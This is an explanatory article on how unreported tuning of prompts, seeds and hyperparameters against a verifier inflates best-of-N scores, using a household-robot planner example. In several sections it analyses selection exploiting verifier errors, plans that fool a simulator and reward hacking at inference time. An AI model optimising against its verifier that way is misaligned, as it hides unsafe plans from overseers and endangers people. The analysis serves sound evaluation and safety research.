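# Developer tuning of prompts, seeds and hyperparameters against verifier scores

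## The search that happens before the reported search

Many AI systems solve problems with a generator, which produces candidates such as plans, programs, proofs or robot controllers, and a verifier, which scores each candidate or accepts or rejects it. The system then uses the candidate with the highest score or the first one that passes. In "best of N", the system keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates. N is the search budget, and descriptions of such systems usually report it. The developers also search. They try different instructions and settings for the generator and keep the ones that lead to good verifier scores, but descriptions rarely report how long they did this.

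A verifier can be a suite of unit tests, a language model acting as judge, a reward model (a network trained to predict how good people would find an output), a proof checker, or a world model, which predicts a plan's outcome. Robotics relies on world models. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes systems that simulate the consequences of several candidate actions, then use the predictions to rank the actions, reject some or filter them for safety before the robot moves. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), an agent proposes sequences of skills, rehearses each one in a learned simulator under several guesses about the unknown physical parameters, and picks the sequence with the highest simulated success rate. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard planner on a block-pushing task, where it evaluates 9,000 action sequences to produce a single plan,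 drawing 300 in each of 30 rounds.

Safety researchers like this arrangement because a trustworthy check could make up for an untrustworthy generator. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, gives the fullest statement of the idea and divides the check into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier, in the paper's narrower sense of the word, supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The generator can stay a black box because only outputs that pass the verifier reach the world. For a household robot, one of the paper's examples, the specification covers cleaning, fetching things and moving safely around people, and the world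 model covers the layouts of homes and the robot's own constraints.

Most working systems offer much less than a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models on a scale from 0 to 5, with a trained black-box simulator at Level 1. They also give a rule for discounting a guarantee when the world model may be wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1% and a hundred steps, that is about 37%. The rule applies only if ε holds for the plan the system chose, and a search that rewards high scores may well favour plans on which the model errs.

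### Why selection finds the verifier's mistakes

Verifier error is the difference between a candidate's score and its true quality or safety. Picking the top scorer favours both good candidates and those the verifier overrates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the top scorer tends to be overrated even when the estimates are unbiased. In their illustration, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85, all of which is error.

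The decision can still be a good one. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the problem is with a naive estimate of the chosen option's value, which comes out too optimistic. Whether the choice suffers too depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between candidates. Jia and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. Their planners rank action sequences by a cost, the distance between the predicted end state and a goal, so lower is better. On Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the cost separated successes from failures very well when the team computed it from what actually happened in the simulator, but only about as well as a coin toss when they computed it from the world model's predictions. A search four times larger lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, yet with one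 world model, DINO-WM, full successes went from 45 to 43. With a second model they rose from 27 to 34, a change that chance could explain. On the block-pushing task, where the predictions were accurate, the larger search raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. More search can therefore help, but it stops helping, and can start to hurt, once errors dominate the ranking.

Verifiers that only accept or reject run into a ceiling instead. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of submitting a correct answer to a given task after N independent attempts:

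S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that a single candidate is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all. If a generator is right one time in five, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then a is 0.18 and s is 0.26. The chance of submitting a correct answer is 18% with one attempt and 66% with ten, and it never exceeds 69% however many attempts are made. The wrong submissions are more worrying for safety. With one attempt, the system submits a wrong answer 8% of the time and usually submits nothing. With unlimited attempts, it always submits an answer, which is wrong 31% of the time.

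Harder problems make this worse, because an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false positive, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found when human experts rechecked accepted answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew 200 programs for each task in a coding benchmark, used its unit tests as the verifier, and applied a penalty whenever a faulty program passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. They exempt proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs, so a longer search adds no false positives.

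The case for capping N is that choosing from more candidates can eventually make the output worse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions the true quality of best-of-N output either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. When quality rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold, and they offer an algorithm for setting N there. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows this rise and fall for several reward models on school mathematics problems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proxy for harm may track human judgement well until a system starts optimising against it, and they require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that optimisation can stop. A simulator score that can always go higher provides no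 such stopping point, so the designer has to set one by limiting N.

When a design relies on a cap, "best of 16" is relevant to safety as well as compute, because it indicates how hard the system optimized against its verifier.

### Twenty configurations, one report

Suppose a team is building a planner for a household robot. A language model writes the plans, and a learned simulator runs each one and scores it from 0 to 100 for finishing the chore and keeping clear of people. Because the team worries about simulator errors, it has the model write exactly 16 plans per chore, and the robot gets the one with the highest score. The team judges the planner by its average score over a fixed set of chores.

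Before the system runs, the developer has to choose a prompt, the written instructions that the language model receives. The developer also chooses the hyperparameters, settings that the system does not learn, such as the temperature, which controls how varied the plans are. The third choice is the seed, the number that starts the random number generator and determines its draws, so they change only when the seed does. A configuration is a complete choice of prompt, hyperparameters and seed, together with the model version and the surrounding code. A trial consists of running one configuration and scoring it with the verifier.

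The first trial scores 71. The developer adds a sentence to the prompt about keeping half a metre away from people and gets 74. A higher temperature gives 70, so the developer undoes that change. Six trials of rewording and adding sample plans bring the score to 77. The tenth trial fixes a bug that had been cutting off the last step of long plans, and the score reaches 79. Five more trials with other hyperparameters reach at most 80. The developer then runs the 80-point settings with five new seeds, which score 76, 84, 78, 79 and 75. The developer uses trial 17, which scored 84, as the planner. The write-up gives its prompt, settings and seed, and reports a simulator score of 84 with best of 16.

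Every statement in that write-up is true, but it mentions only 16 of the 320 plans that the simulator scored for each chore. The developer chose among twenty averages and never picked the best of 320 plans for any single chore, so how much this kind of selection adds has to be calculated separately, not by replacing 16 with 320. A safe value of N depends on the generator as well as the verifier, so a cap on N that suited the first configuration may not suit the seventeenth.

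Some of the 13-point gain between the first trial and the reported one is luck, which disappears when the team repeats the run or the scoring. The other four seeds averaged 77, which suggests that a good part of the last jump was luck. The rest of the gain is a persistent effect, which returns on fresh runs. Some of it comes from the bug repair, which made the plans better. But one of the sample plans may also have taught the model to cut close behind people in chairs, which loses no points in a simulator where seated people never move. Any gain from that would return on every rerun too, but it would be verifier error.

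Small prompt changes are a normal part of development. In his essay *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), the roboticist Tom Silver describes how they accumulate over a long project: "A little tweak here today, a little rephrasing there next week". Each change is a step of optimisation against the test that will later supply the headline result. Silver accepts prompt engineering if it is done on separate validation tasks. Publishing the final prompt is now standard practice, but reviewers often cannot tell from it how much fiddling was involved.

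Jia and colleagues provide an example of this separation in robot planning. They set aside 64 block-pushing tasks for every analysis and design decision on that problem, and wrote down nearly all their protocols before starting the relevant runs. They disclose that one arm of the study started 34 minutes before its protocol was final, though nobody had read its results by then.

### Choices that need no intent to cheat

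Psychologists call this kind of freedom "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). It refers to the decisions about collecting and analysing data that an investigator may make after seeing results, such as which measure to use or whether to recruit a few more people. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect, 15,000 samples at a time, and tested for an effect at the usual threshold, which should produce a false positive in 5% of them. They then let the simulated researcher use some common forms of flexibility.

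| Flexibility allowed | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding ten observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Deciding whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Reporting all three conditions or any two of them | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. With enough undisclosed choices, the analysis showed that the Beatles song had made its listeners nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = .040). They attributed such results to ambiguity about the right analysis combined with the wish for a particular answer, and explicitly not to malice.

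Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that a researcher can have the problem after running just one test. They imagine a study of whether Democrats' and Republicans' scores on a mathematics test depend on whether its questions concern health care or the military. A sensible theory could explain the expected pattern if it appeared only among men, and another could explain it if it appeared only among women. The researcher looks at the data, runs the one analysis that seems reasonable, and can honestly say they did not fish for a result. But different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable analysis, and the usual calculation of significance does not account for this. Gelman and Loken came to regret terms like "fishing" and "p-hacking", partly because people who know they did not fish conclude that they don't have the problem.

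A tuning loop, the cycle of changing the configuration, checking the score and keeping or dropping the change, contains both problems. A developer who keeps the best of twenty trials can see that they are selecting, but the forking paths are harder to see. Suppose the first configuration scored 84 and the developer stopped there, but would have kept tuning if it had scored 71. A complete log would show only one trial. Gelman (2016) argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that it isn't enough to know how many analyses somebody ran, because one also has to know what they would have done had the data come out differently.

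Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, extends the argument to research on language models, where researchers choose the prompt, model, temperature, seed, retry rules and method of parsing answers. Another trial with a model takes seconds and costs pennies, far less than the weeks and money needed for one with human subjects. To show how much these choices can change results, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull estimates towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Vaccaro does not regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct, but holds that readers need to know about it, and proposes preregistration, which means publicly committing to a plan before collecting data.

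Trying many configurations differs from trying many analyses in psychology because it can improve the thing being measured. A psychologist's twenty analyses leave the facts about people unchanged and make the account of them worse, but a developer who tries twenty configurations may end up with a better planner. The bug repair in trial ten was useful regardless of how it was found. Gelman and Loken themselves say that multiple comparisons would not be a huge problem where real differences are large and measurement is precise, which is close to what Jia and colleagues found about searching against a world model. The developer's position is worse in another respect, because the chosen configuration is then used to generate the robot's plans and any verifier error it picked up carries over into them, whereas a false finding in a journal has no such effect until somebody relies on it.

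So "best of 16" leaves out the trials that shaped the generator before its final run, and those that would have followed if the scores had been lower. If the verifier is a sound proof checker, this omission cannot make an invalid proof pass, but it can still make the generator's success rate look too high. The omission also matters less if the reported score comes from a held-out verifier, whose scores played no part in the tuning. The robot team has neither a sound proof checker nor a held-out verifier, and the same simulator guided all twenty trials and produced the score of 84. It is still unclear how much the other nineteen trials inflated that score and weakened the protection that the cap was supposed to give.

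## How much selection unreported trials can add

Suppose the robot team had written down all twenty configurations before running any, then run each with 16 plans per chore. Fixing the list in advance allows exact arithmetic. The developer's process in the example is harder to analyse because each change depended on earlier scores.

How much selection unreported trials add depends on what the team keeps. It might keep the highest-scoring plan that the twenty trials produced for a chore. More often, it keeps a configuration and uses it to write new plans. Keeping a plan is the simpler case and adds the most selection.

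### A ceiling for rare failures

Some plans fool the simulator. They might exploit a gap in its physics, for example, and get a high score for something that would injure a person. Let p_j be the chance that a single plan from configuration j is of this kind. With m configurations and n plans from each, the kept plan can only be bad if at least one of the plans drawn was bad, and the chance of that is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

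P(kept plan is bad) ≤ n × (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m) = m × n × p̄

Here p̄ is the average of p_j over the configurations tried. The plans need not be independent, and the verifier can rank them in any way.

If p̄ is 1 in 10,000, the ceiling is 0.16% for a single trial of 16 plans and 3.2% for twenty such trials. Over a thousand chores, that is an average of at most 1.6 bad plans with one trial and 32 with twenty. A reader who knows only about "best of 16" would calculate the lower ceiling, 0.16%.

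This is an upper bound, and the true chance can be much lower. The sum counts a trial with two bad plans twice, which matters once bad plans become common. At 320 independent draws the double counting hardly matters, since the chance of at least one bad plan is 3.15%. It matters more if a configuration tends to produce the same plan repeatedly, because sixteen copies of one plan give only one chance of a bad plan. The biggest reason the bound exceeds the true chance is usually that a bad plan must also win, and the team never uses one that gets a middling score from the simulator.

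Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, separate the chance that an unsafe response appears from the chance that it wins. They study systems that draw N responses, discard those that a learned safety model rejects, and return the remaining one that a learned reward model scores highest. In their experiments with language models, the chance that an unsafe response outranked every safe one rose with N, and this drove the increase in unsafe selections. So the ceiling may be quite loose for a small search and tighter for a larger one.

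They also construct a case with almost no slack. The generator has two possible outputs, and the unsafe one, which it produces with probability ε, passes the filter and gets the higher reward score. Best of N then returns the unsafe output with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. The average errors of both learned models shrink towards zero as ε does, so a long enough search can still find the unsafe output when average accuracy is good. With ε at 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 draws make an unsafe choice 95% likely. That is nearly 1,900 trials of 16 draws each, which would be a lot for a person to run but is feasible for a program that tunes overnight.

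### Trials that differ only by seed

If the twenty configurations share a prompt, settings and model and differ only in their seeds, all 320 plans come from the same distribution. Keeping the best plan is therefore best of 320, not best of 16, even though the draws were split into twenty runs.

Researchers often measure how far such a search moves the output away from what the generator would normally produce. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for each output, take the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made it, then average over the outputs that selection returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best of N the calculation is short. Rank every possible plan by score and let u be the fraction of the generator's output that scores below it. Before selection u is uniform between 0 and 1. After selection it has density N × u^(N−1), because the other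 N − 1 draws must all fall below it. The average of log u under this new density is −1/N, so the divergence is

log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 4.8 nats for N = 320. The nineteen unreported trials therefore add more divergence than the reported search produces.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound, though much of the literature treats it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. The formula assumes that no output appears twice among the N draws. If no single output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is 480δ for 16 draws but about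 204,000δ for 320. A language model writing long plans at a high temperature will probably satisfy the assumption. If a low temperature yields only ten plans, all equally likely, the assumption fails and the divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats.

The divergence is an average, and a safety case may depend more on the output whose probability rises most. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a family of related measures, and the bound on the strictest measure approaches log N. This means best of N makes no output more than N times as likely as it was before. For merged trials, this is the same ceiling as in the previous section, a factor of 16 for the reported search and 320 for the real one.

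### What happens to the average error

The optimizer's curse applies to the ordinary winner, which a ceiling on rare failures does not describe. Suppose every score is right on average. The top score is at least as high as the score of the truly best option, so its average is at least that option's true value. The option with the top score is worth no more than the best one. On average, then, the winner's score is at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher whenever errors can change which option wins.

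How much the winner's score overstates its true value depends on how different the options really are. Smith and Winkler published simulated figures for three options in 2006, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them after a reader found a mistake. When the options are equally good, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, as the original paper reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. Across these three cases, the chance of picking the best option rises from a third to 73% and then 98%. The overestimate is therefore small when the candidates differ a lot, but it shrinks more slowly than the original figures suggested.

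For a longer search, a model in which true value also varies is useful. Each plan's score is its true value plus a verifier error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference page, lists 1.766 as the average maximum of 16 standard normal draws, and its fitted polynomial gives 2.898 for 320. Multiplying by √2 gives average winning scores of 2.50 and 4.10. Value and error have the same distribution, so each makes up half of the winning score on average, and the selected plan's expected error is 1.25 with 16 draws and 2.05 with 320.

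The expected true value also rises from 1.25 to 2.05, so in this model the unreported trials improve the planner. The only harm is that the score overstates the result by more than a reader would expect. When errors and true values have unequal spreads, error's share of the winning score equals its share of the variance. If errors have twice the standard deviation of true values, they make up four fifths of the winning score.

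The table extends this to other numbers of trials, assuming 16 plans per trial, identical settings and independent draws. For the longest search, it calculates the expected maximum as (0.2069 × ln ln N + 0.942)^4, a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

| Trials | Plans (N) | Ceiling for a 1-in-10,000 failure | Chance such a plan appears | Divergence bound (nats) | Expected error of the winner |
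|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.8% | 0.80% | 3.4 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 320 | 3.2% | 3.15% | 4.8 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 16% | 14.8% | 6.4 | 2.39 |

Running twenty trials instead of one multiplies the ceiling by twenty but raises the average error by only 64%. A few extra trials are therefore a fairly small concern for a team worried about an inflated headline score, but a serious one for a team that relies on the ceiling to keep out a rare, dangerous plan.

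### When errors have heavy tails

True value keeps rising in that calculation because of the normal distribution. Very large normal errors are so rare that a plan with an extreme score is probably both good and somewhat overrated. If the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution instead, where extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error and is almost no evidence of the plan's quality.

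Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, assuming that true value and error are independent. As the threshold rises, average true value grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, average true value falls back to its level without selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that with power-law errors the score can become negatively correlated with the goal.

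The largest error also grows much faster with the number of draws when errors are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected maximum of N heavy-tailed draws grows at most like (log N)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like errors and below 1 for heavy-tailed ones. For a Weibull distribution with θ = 1/2, a standard heavy-tailed example, the largest of 16 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 320 averages about 8.9. For a normal distribution, the averages are about 1.8 and 2.9.

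A simulator that scores plans from 0 to 100 can't make unlimited errors, but a single fault can have much the same effect. Suppose that in the normal model one plan in 1,000, regardless of its quality, scores higher than any ordinary plan. Such a plan wins any search that includes one, and its true value averages zero. With one trial of 16 plans, the fault rarely appears and the winner's expected true value is 1.23. That value rises to 1.61 after eight trials, then falls to 1.49 after twenty and 0.48 after a hundred, far worse than stopping after the first. A cap of 16 plans would keep a team well short of the point where more searching lowers the expected true value, but enough unreported trials would take the team past it.

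It is hard to tell which case applies to a real verifier. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that scores mostly looked normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and they give an example where light tails are not enough. In it, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is two for outputs near the middle and zero for very good and very bad ones. Since only mediocre outputs can be badly overrated, they come to make up most of the highest scores. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value of the selected output therefore approaches a limit instead of growing indefinitely. The paper gives this limit as zero, but it is actually the top of the middle range, one standard deviation above average. A simulator that is accurate for plainly good and plainly bad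 plans but unreliable in between would have the same problem.

### Keeping the configuration and running it again

A developer who keeps the configuration with the highest average score uses it to write 16 new plans for each new chore. The developer discards the twenty old sets of plans, so any luck that made one set look good does not carry over to the new plans.

A configuration's score in its trial, measured from the average of all the configurations, has three parts:

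score − average = real quality + persistent verifier error + luck

Real quality is how much better the chosen configuration's plans are than those of the average configuration. Persistent verifier error is how much more the simulator overrates them. Luck comes from the particular plans drawn and any randomness in scoring. Even the average configuration's score is too high, because every trial already picks the top scorer of 16 plans for each chore. Gelman's post on the optimizer's curse describes this situation, where somebody makes the best-looking choice in each of many cases and then averages the estimates. Averaging doesn't remove the overestimate, and choosing among configurations adds to it.

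If the three parts are independent and normally distributed across the configurations on the list, the expected size of each part in the winning score is

(variance of that part ÷ total variance) × (winning score − average)

This is called a shrinkage formula because it pulls a high score back towards the average. Suppose the twenty configurations average 75, and the standard deviation across them is 3 points for real quality, 2 for persistent verifier error and about 3.5 for luck, which is roughly the spread of the five seeds in the robot example. The variances are 9, 4 and about 12, which add up to about 25, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 5. The expected maximum of twenty standard normal draws is 1.87, so the best of the twenty should score about 84.

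If the winner does score 84, the 9 points above average divide as follows:

| Part of the score | Expected points | Returns on a fresh run? | Improves the plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 3.24 | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent verifier error | 1.44 | Yes | No |
| Luck | 4.32 | No | No |

A fresh run of the winning configuration should score about 79.7. Luck drops out because the new draws are independent of the selection. The other two parts return because they belong to the configuration, as the bug repair and the habit of cutting behind people in chairs do. A rerun therefore exposes the luck as a 4-point drop, but it can't distinguish the remaining 1.44 points of error from improvement.

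Using four times as many chores in the test set should reduce the variance due to luck from 12 to about 3. The expected luck in the winning score drops from 4.5 points to 1.4, but the real gain rises only from 3.4 to 4.2. The persistent verifier error also rises, from 1.5 to 1.9, because a more precise comparison makes it easier to select for whatever the simulator consistently rewards.

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, also define signal as what a replication would preserve and noise as what would change. They bound the noise in a reported result by σ√(2I), where σ measures the noise in each score and I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, that is, how much the choice depends on them. When the choice is the highest-scoring of m equally good options, I is log m, which gives a bound of 8.5 points of luck in the robot example.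 The actual figure is 6.5 points if the twenty configurations are equally good and 4.5 with the differences assumed above. Like the formula, the bound covers luck but not persistent verifier error.

Luck can change a model's rank on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into a score for each model. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was entirely luck, and its size is unsurprising given margins of error of around 20 points. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and that gap may contain all three parts. Singh and colleagues also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If the published margins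 are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high. Meta's variants presumably differed, so some of any gain from choosing among them was probably real.

Some companies that run many experiments and act on the winners already use shrinkage. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports less bias than existing methods in evaluations on real experiments at Meta. Applying the formula to a tuning loop requires the average and spread of all twenty scores, so a developer who kept only the winner can't correct for the other trials. Even with every score, the developer needs information from outside the verifier to separate real quality from persistent verifier error.

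### The ceiling after a fresh run

Rerunning the winning configuration also changes the risk from rare failures. The final planner draws only n plans per chore, all from that configuration, so its chance of using a bad one is at most n times the configuration's p_j. If the trials differed only by seed, p_j is the same for all of them, so discarding the old plans undoes the extra search and the ceiling returns to 0.16%, however many trials there were.

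If the configurations differ, the ceiling of m × n × p̄ still holds, and the fresh run can come close to it. Suppose nineteen of the twenty configurations never produce the plan that fools the simulator, and the last produces it once in 500 draws. The average is still 1 in 10,000. If the team chooses that last configuration, a bad plan appears among the 16 for 3.15% of new chores, close to the ceiling of 3.2%, even though the write-up reports the size of the final search accurately.

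But the team is unlikely to choose it for that reason. Suppose a fooling plan scores 20 points more than the plan it displaces. If this happens in 3.15% of chores, it adds only 0.6 points to the configuration's average, against a spread of 5 points. That raises the configuration's chance of winning from 5% to about 6%. The average risk for the final planner is then roughly 0.2%, slightly above the 0.16% for a single trial.

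Choosing by average score favors configurations that exploit common faults in the verifier much more than those that exploit rare ones, because a habit that earns an undeserved point or two on most chores has far more influence on the average. A configuration with a bad habit that adds 5 points to its average wins about 23% of the time instead of 5%. If it wins, the robot repeats the habit in many homes.

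## Choosing seeds and keeping the lucky run

A new seed is the easiest trial to run. The developer changes one number and leaves the prompt, settings and code alone, so a higher score doesn't mean the method has improved. The robot team found its 84 this way. Whether this does harm depends on why the seed scored well and what the team then deploys.

Sometimes the score itself is noisy. A simulator may add random disturbances, human judges may disagree, or the test may contain too few tasks to be representative. A seed can then score well by luck. Scoring its output again with new disturbances, judges or tasks shows whether it did.

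A deterministic verifier always gives the same candidate the same score. Suppose a team trains a robot controller, a program that turns sensor readings into movements, with each of several seeds. The team scores the resulting controllers in a deterministic simulator and installs the highest-scoring one in every robot. If the simulator overrates that controller, scoring it again gives the same number. Training with a new seed would probably give a lower score, but that is evidence about the training method, and the robots would still run the overrated controller.

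If true quality and verifier error vary independently across seeds, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score among twenty controllers is 5.3 points above the average. About 2.6 of those points are verifier error, and every home receives the controller chosen partly because of that error.

The household planner writes new plans for every chore, so a lucky seed's advantage doesn't carry over to new chores. Rerunning the winning seed on the same chores should still reproduce the score of 84. Publishing the seed therefore lets other people check that score, but not whether it would hold elsewhere.

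### Are lucky seeds really better?

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried 10,000 seeds for an image classifier and found a gap in accuracy of nearly 2 percentage points between the best and the worst. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether such gaps carry over to new images by training 60,000 networks that differed only by seed. On average, they classified 94.42% of the test images correctly, and some exceeded 95%. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so almost all the variation came from which images happened to be in the test.

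One exception was BERT-Large, an older language model whose training is unstable, which Jordan also fine-tuned 1,000 times. Its test error had a standard deviation of 2.24 points across seeds, and Jordan estimated that 2.08 points would remain on an unlimited supply of test data, so a good seed does give a better model in this case. Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that developers should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter. Jordan's results suggest limiting that advice to unstable training. Developers can tell which case applies by checking whether the seeds that score best on one set of tasks also do well on another.

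Accuracy also varied more between seeds when the test data were unlike the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on the usual test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Controllers that perform equally well in a simulator may likewise differ in real homes, and their simulator scores may not show which is better.

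### How the gain grows with more seeds

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) contains the largest measurement of seed selection, covering 2,047 tabular datasets. On each dataset, a model learns to sort rows into two classes. Roth measures performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Each comparison runs a clean procedure and a flawed one on the same data with the same five-fold cross-validation, in which every row is scored by a model that did not train on it. The difference in AUC is the effect of the flaw. For seeds, the flaw is reporting the best result instead of the average.

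Roth gives two figures for the gain from picking the best of ten seeds. The larger, +0.045, comes from an experiment that tried only ten seeds and found a gain on 92% of datasets. The smaller, +0.016, comes from an experiment that tried between 5 and 100 seeds on 1,965 datasets, where the gain reached +0.026 at 100 seeds. Those gains were for random forests, which combine many randomly grown decision trees. Logistic regression gained nothing in the second experiment because it learns the same model whatever the seed. The two experiments presumably measured the gain in different ways, since a slightly different set of datasets can't explain a nearly threefold gap between the ten-seed figures. The second experiment shows how the gain grows with more seeds, but neither figure is a general estimate of what ten seeds add.

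Roth fits a logarithmic curve to the five measured gains, in which a tenfold increase in seeds adds about 0.01. The luck model from the previous section fits equally well. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.0105, a value chosen here to match the data, the expected gains agree with all five measurements to three decimal places.

| Seeds tried | Measured gain in AUC | Gain expected from normal luck |
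|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

The first few seeds therefore account for most of the inflation in the score. At 1,000 seeds, which an automated agent could try overnight, the luck model predicts a gain of 0.034 and Roth's curve predicts 0.037.

Roth also cut datasets down to various sizes. The average gain from ten seeds was 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.059 with 2,000, 0.007 with 5,000, 0.005 with 10,000 and 0.003 with 100,000. Seed luck becomes small on large tests, but 5,000 rows, where Roth concludes that the effect vanishes, is not a reliable threshold. Luck should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, which would take the gain from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000, not 0.007. A change of datasets may explain part of the steeper drop, since the averages up to 2,000 rows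 cover 239 datasets, those at 5,000 and 10,000 cover only the 152 largest, and the one at 100,000 covers 94.

Roth treats the whole gain as luck because Roth assumes that different seeds produce equally good models, but acknowledges not having measured whether they do. Jordan's split test is one way to check that assumption.

### Small tests of reasoning models

Developers often test language models on far fewer than 5,000 problems. The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds for nine models, each run with 20 seeds on this and two other mathematics tests. The seeds changed only the answers that the models sampled. Moving the same model to another computing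 cluster also changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models with ten seeds on the smallest tests. One starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7 on the 2024 AIME with a standard deviation of 4.8. If its scores are roughly normal, the best of ten runs would average about 36. A developer who reported only that best run could thus beat the average scores of seven of the nine models that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The team found robust, significant improvements across benchmarks in only one of the nine, DeepScaleR.

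Training seeds can matter as much. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs that trained a model to reason in Greek and differed only in the seed. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any change to the data or training recipe produced. The weakest run left out the required answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. That looks like a lasting fault in one trained model, which new test questions would not remove.

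*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many seeds a developer needs to establish an improvement from reinforcement learning. If the standard deviation between training runs is 5 points, a 3-point gain takes 44 seeds and a 2-point gain takes about 99, because the number of seeds needed quadruples when the gain is halved.

An easier precaution is to measure how much improvement appears when nothing has changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, did this for claims that a language model had taught itself to solve new problems. Under a common criterion, a problem counts as new if the original model never solved it in a fixed number of attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. They evaluated the same untrained model twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time. In the second run, it solved 7 of the 25 AIME problems (28%) that it had missed in the first, and these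 would count as new under the criterion.

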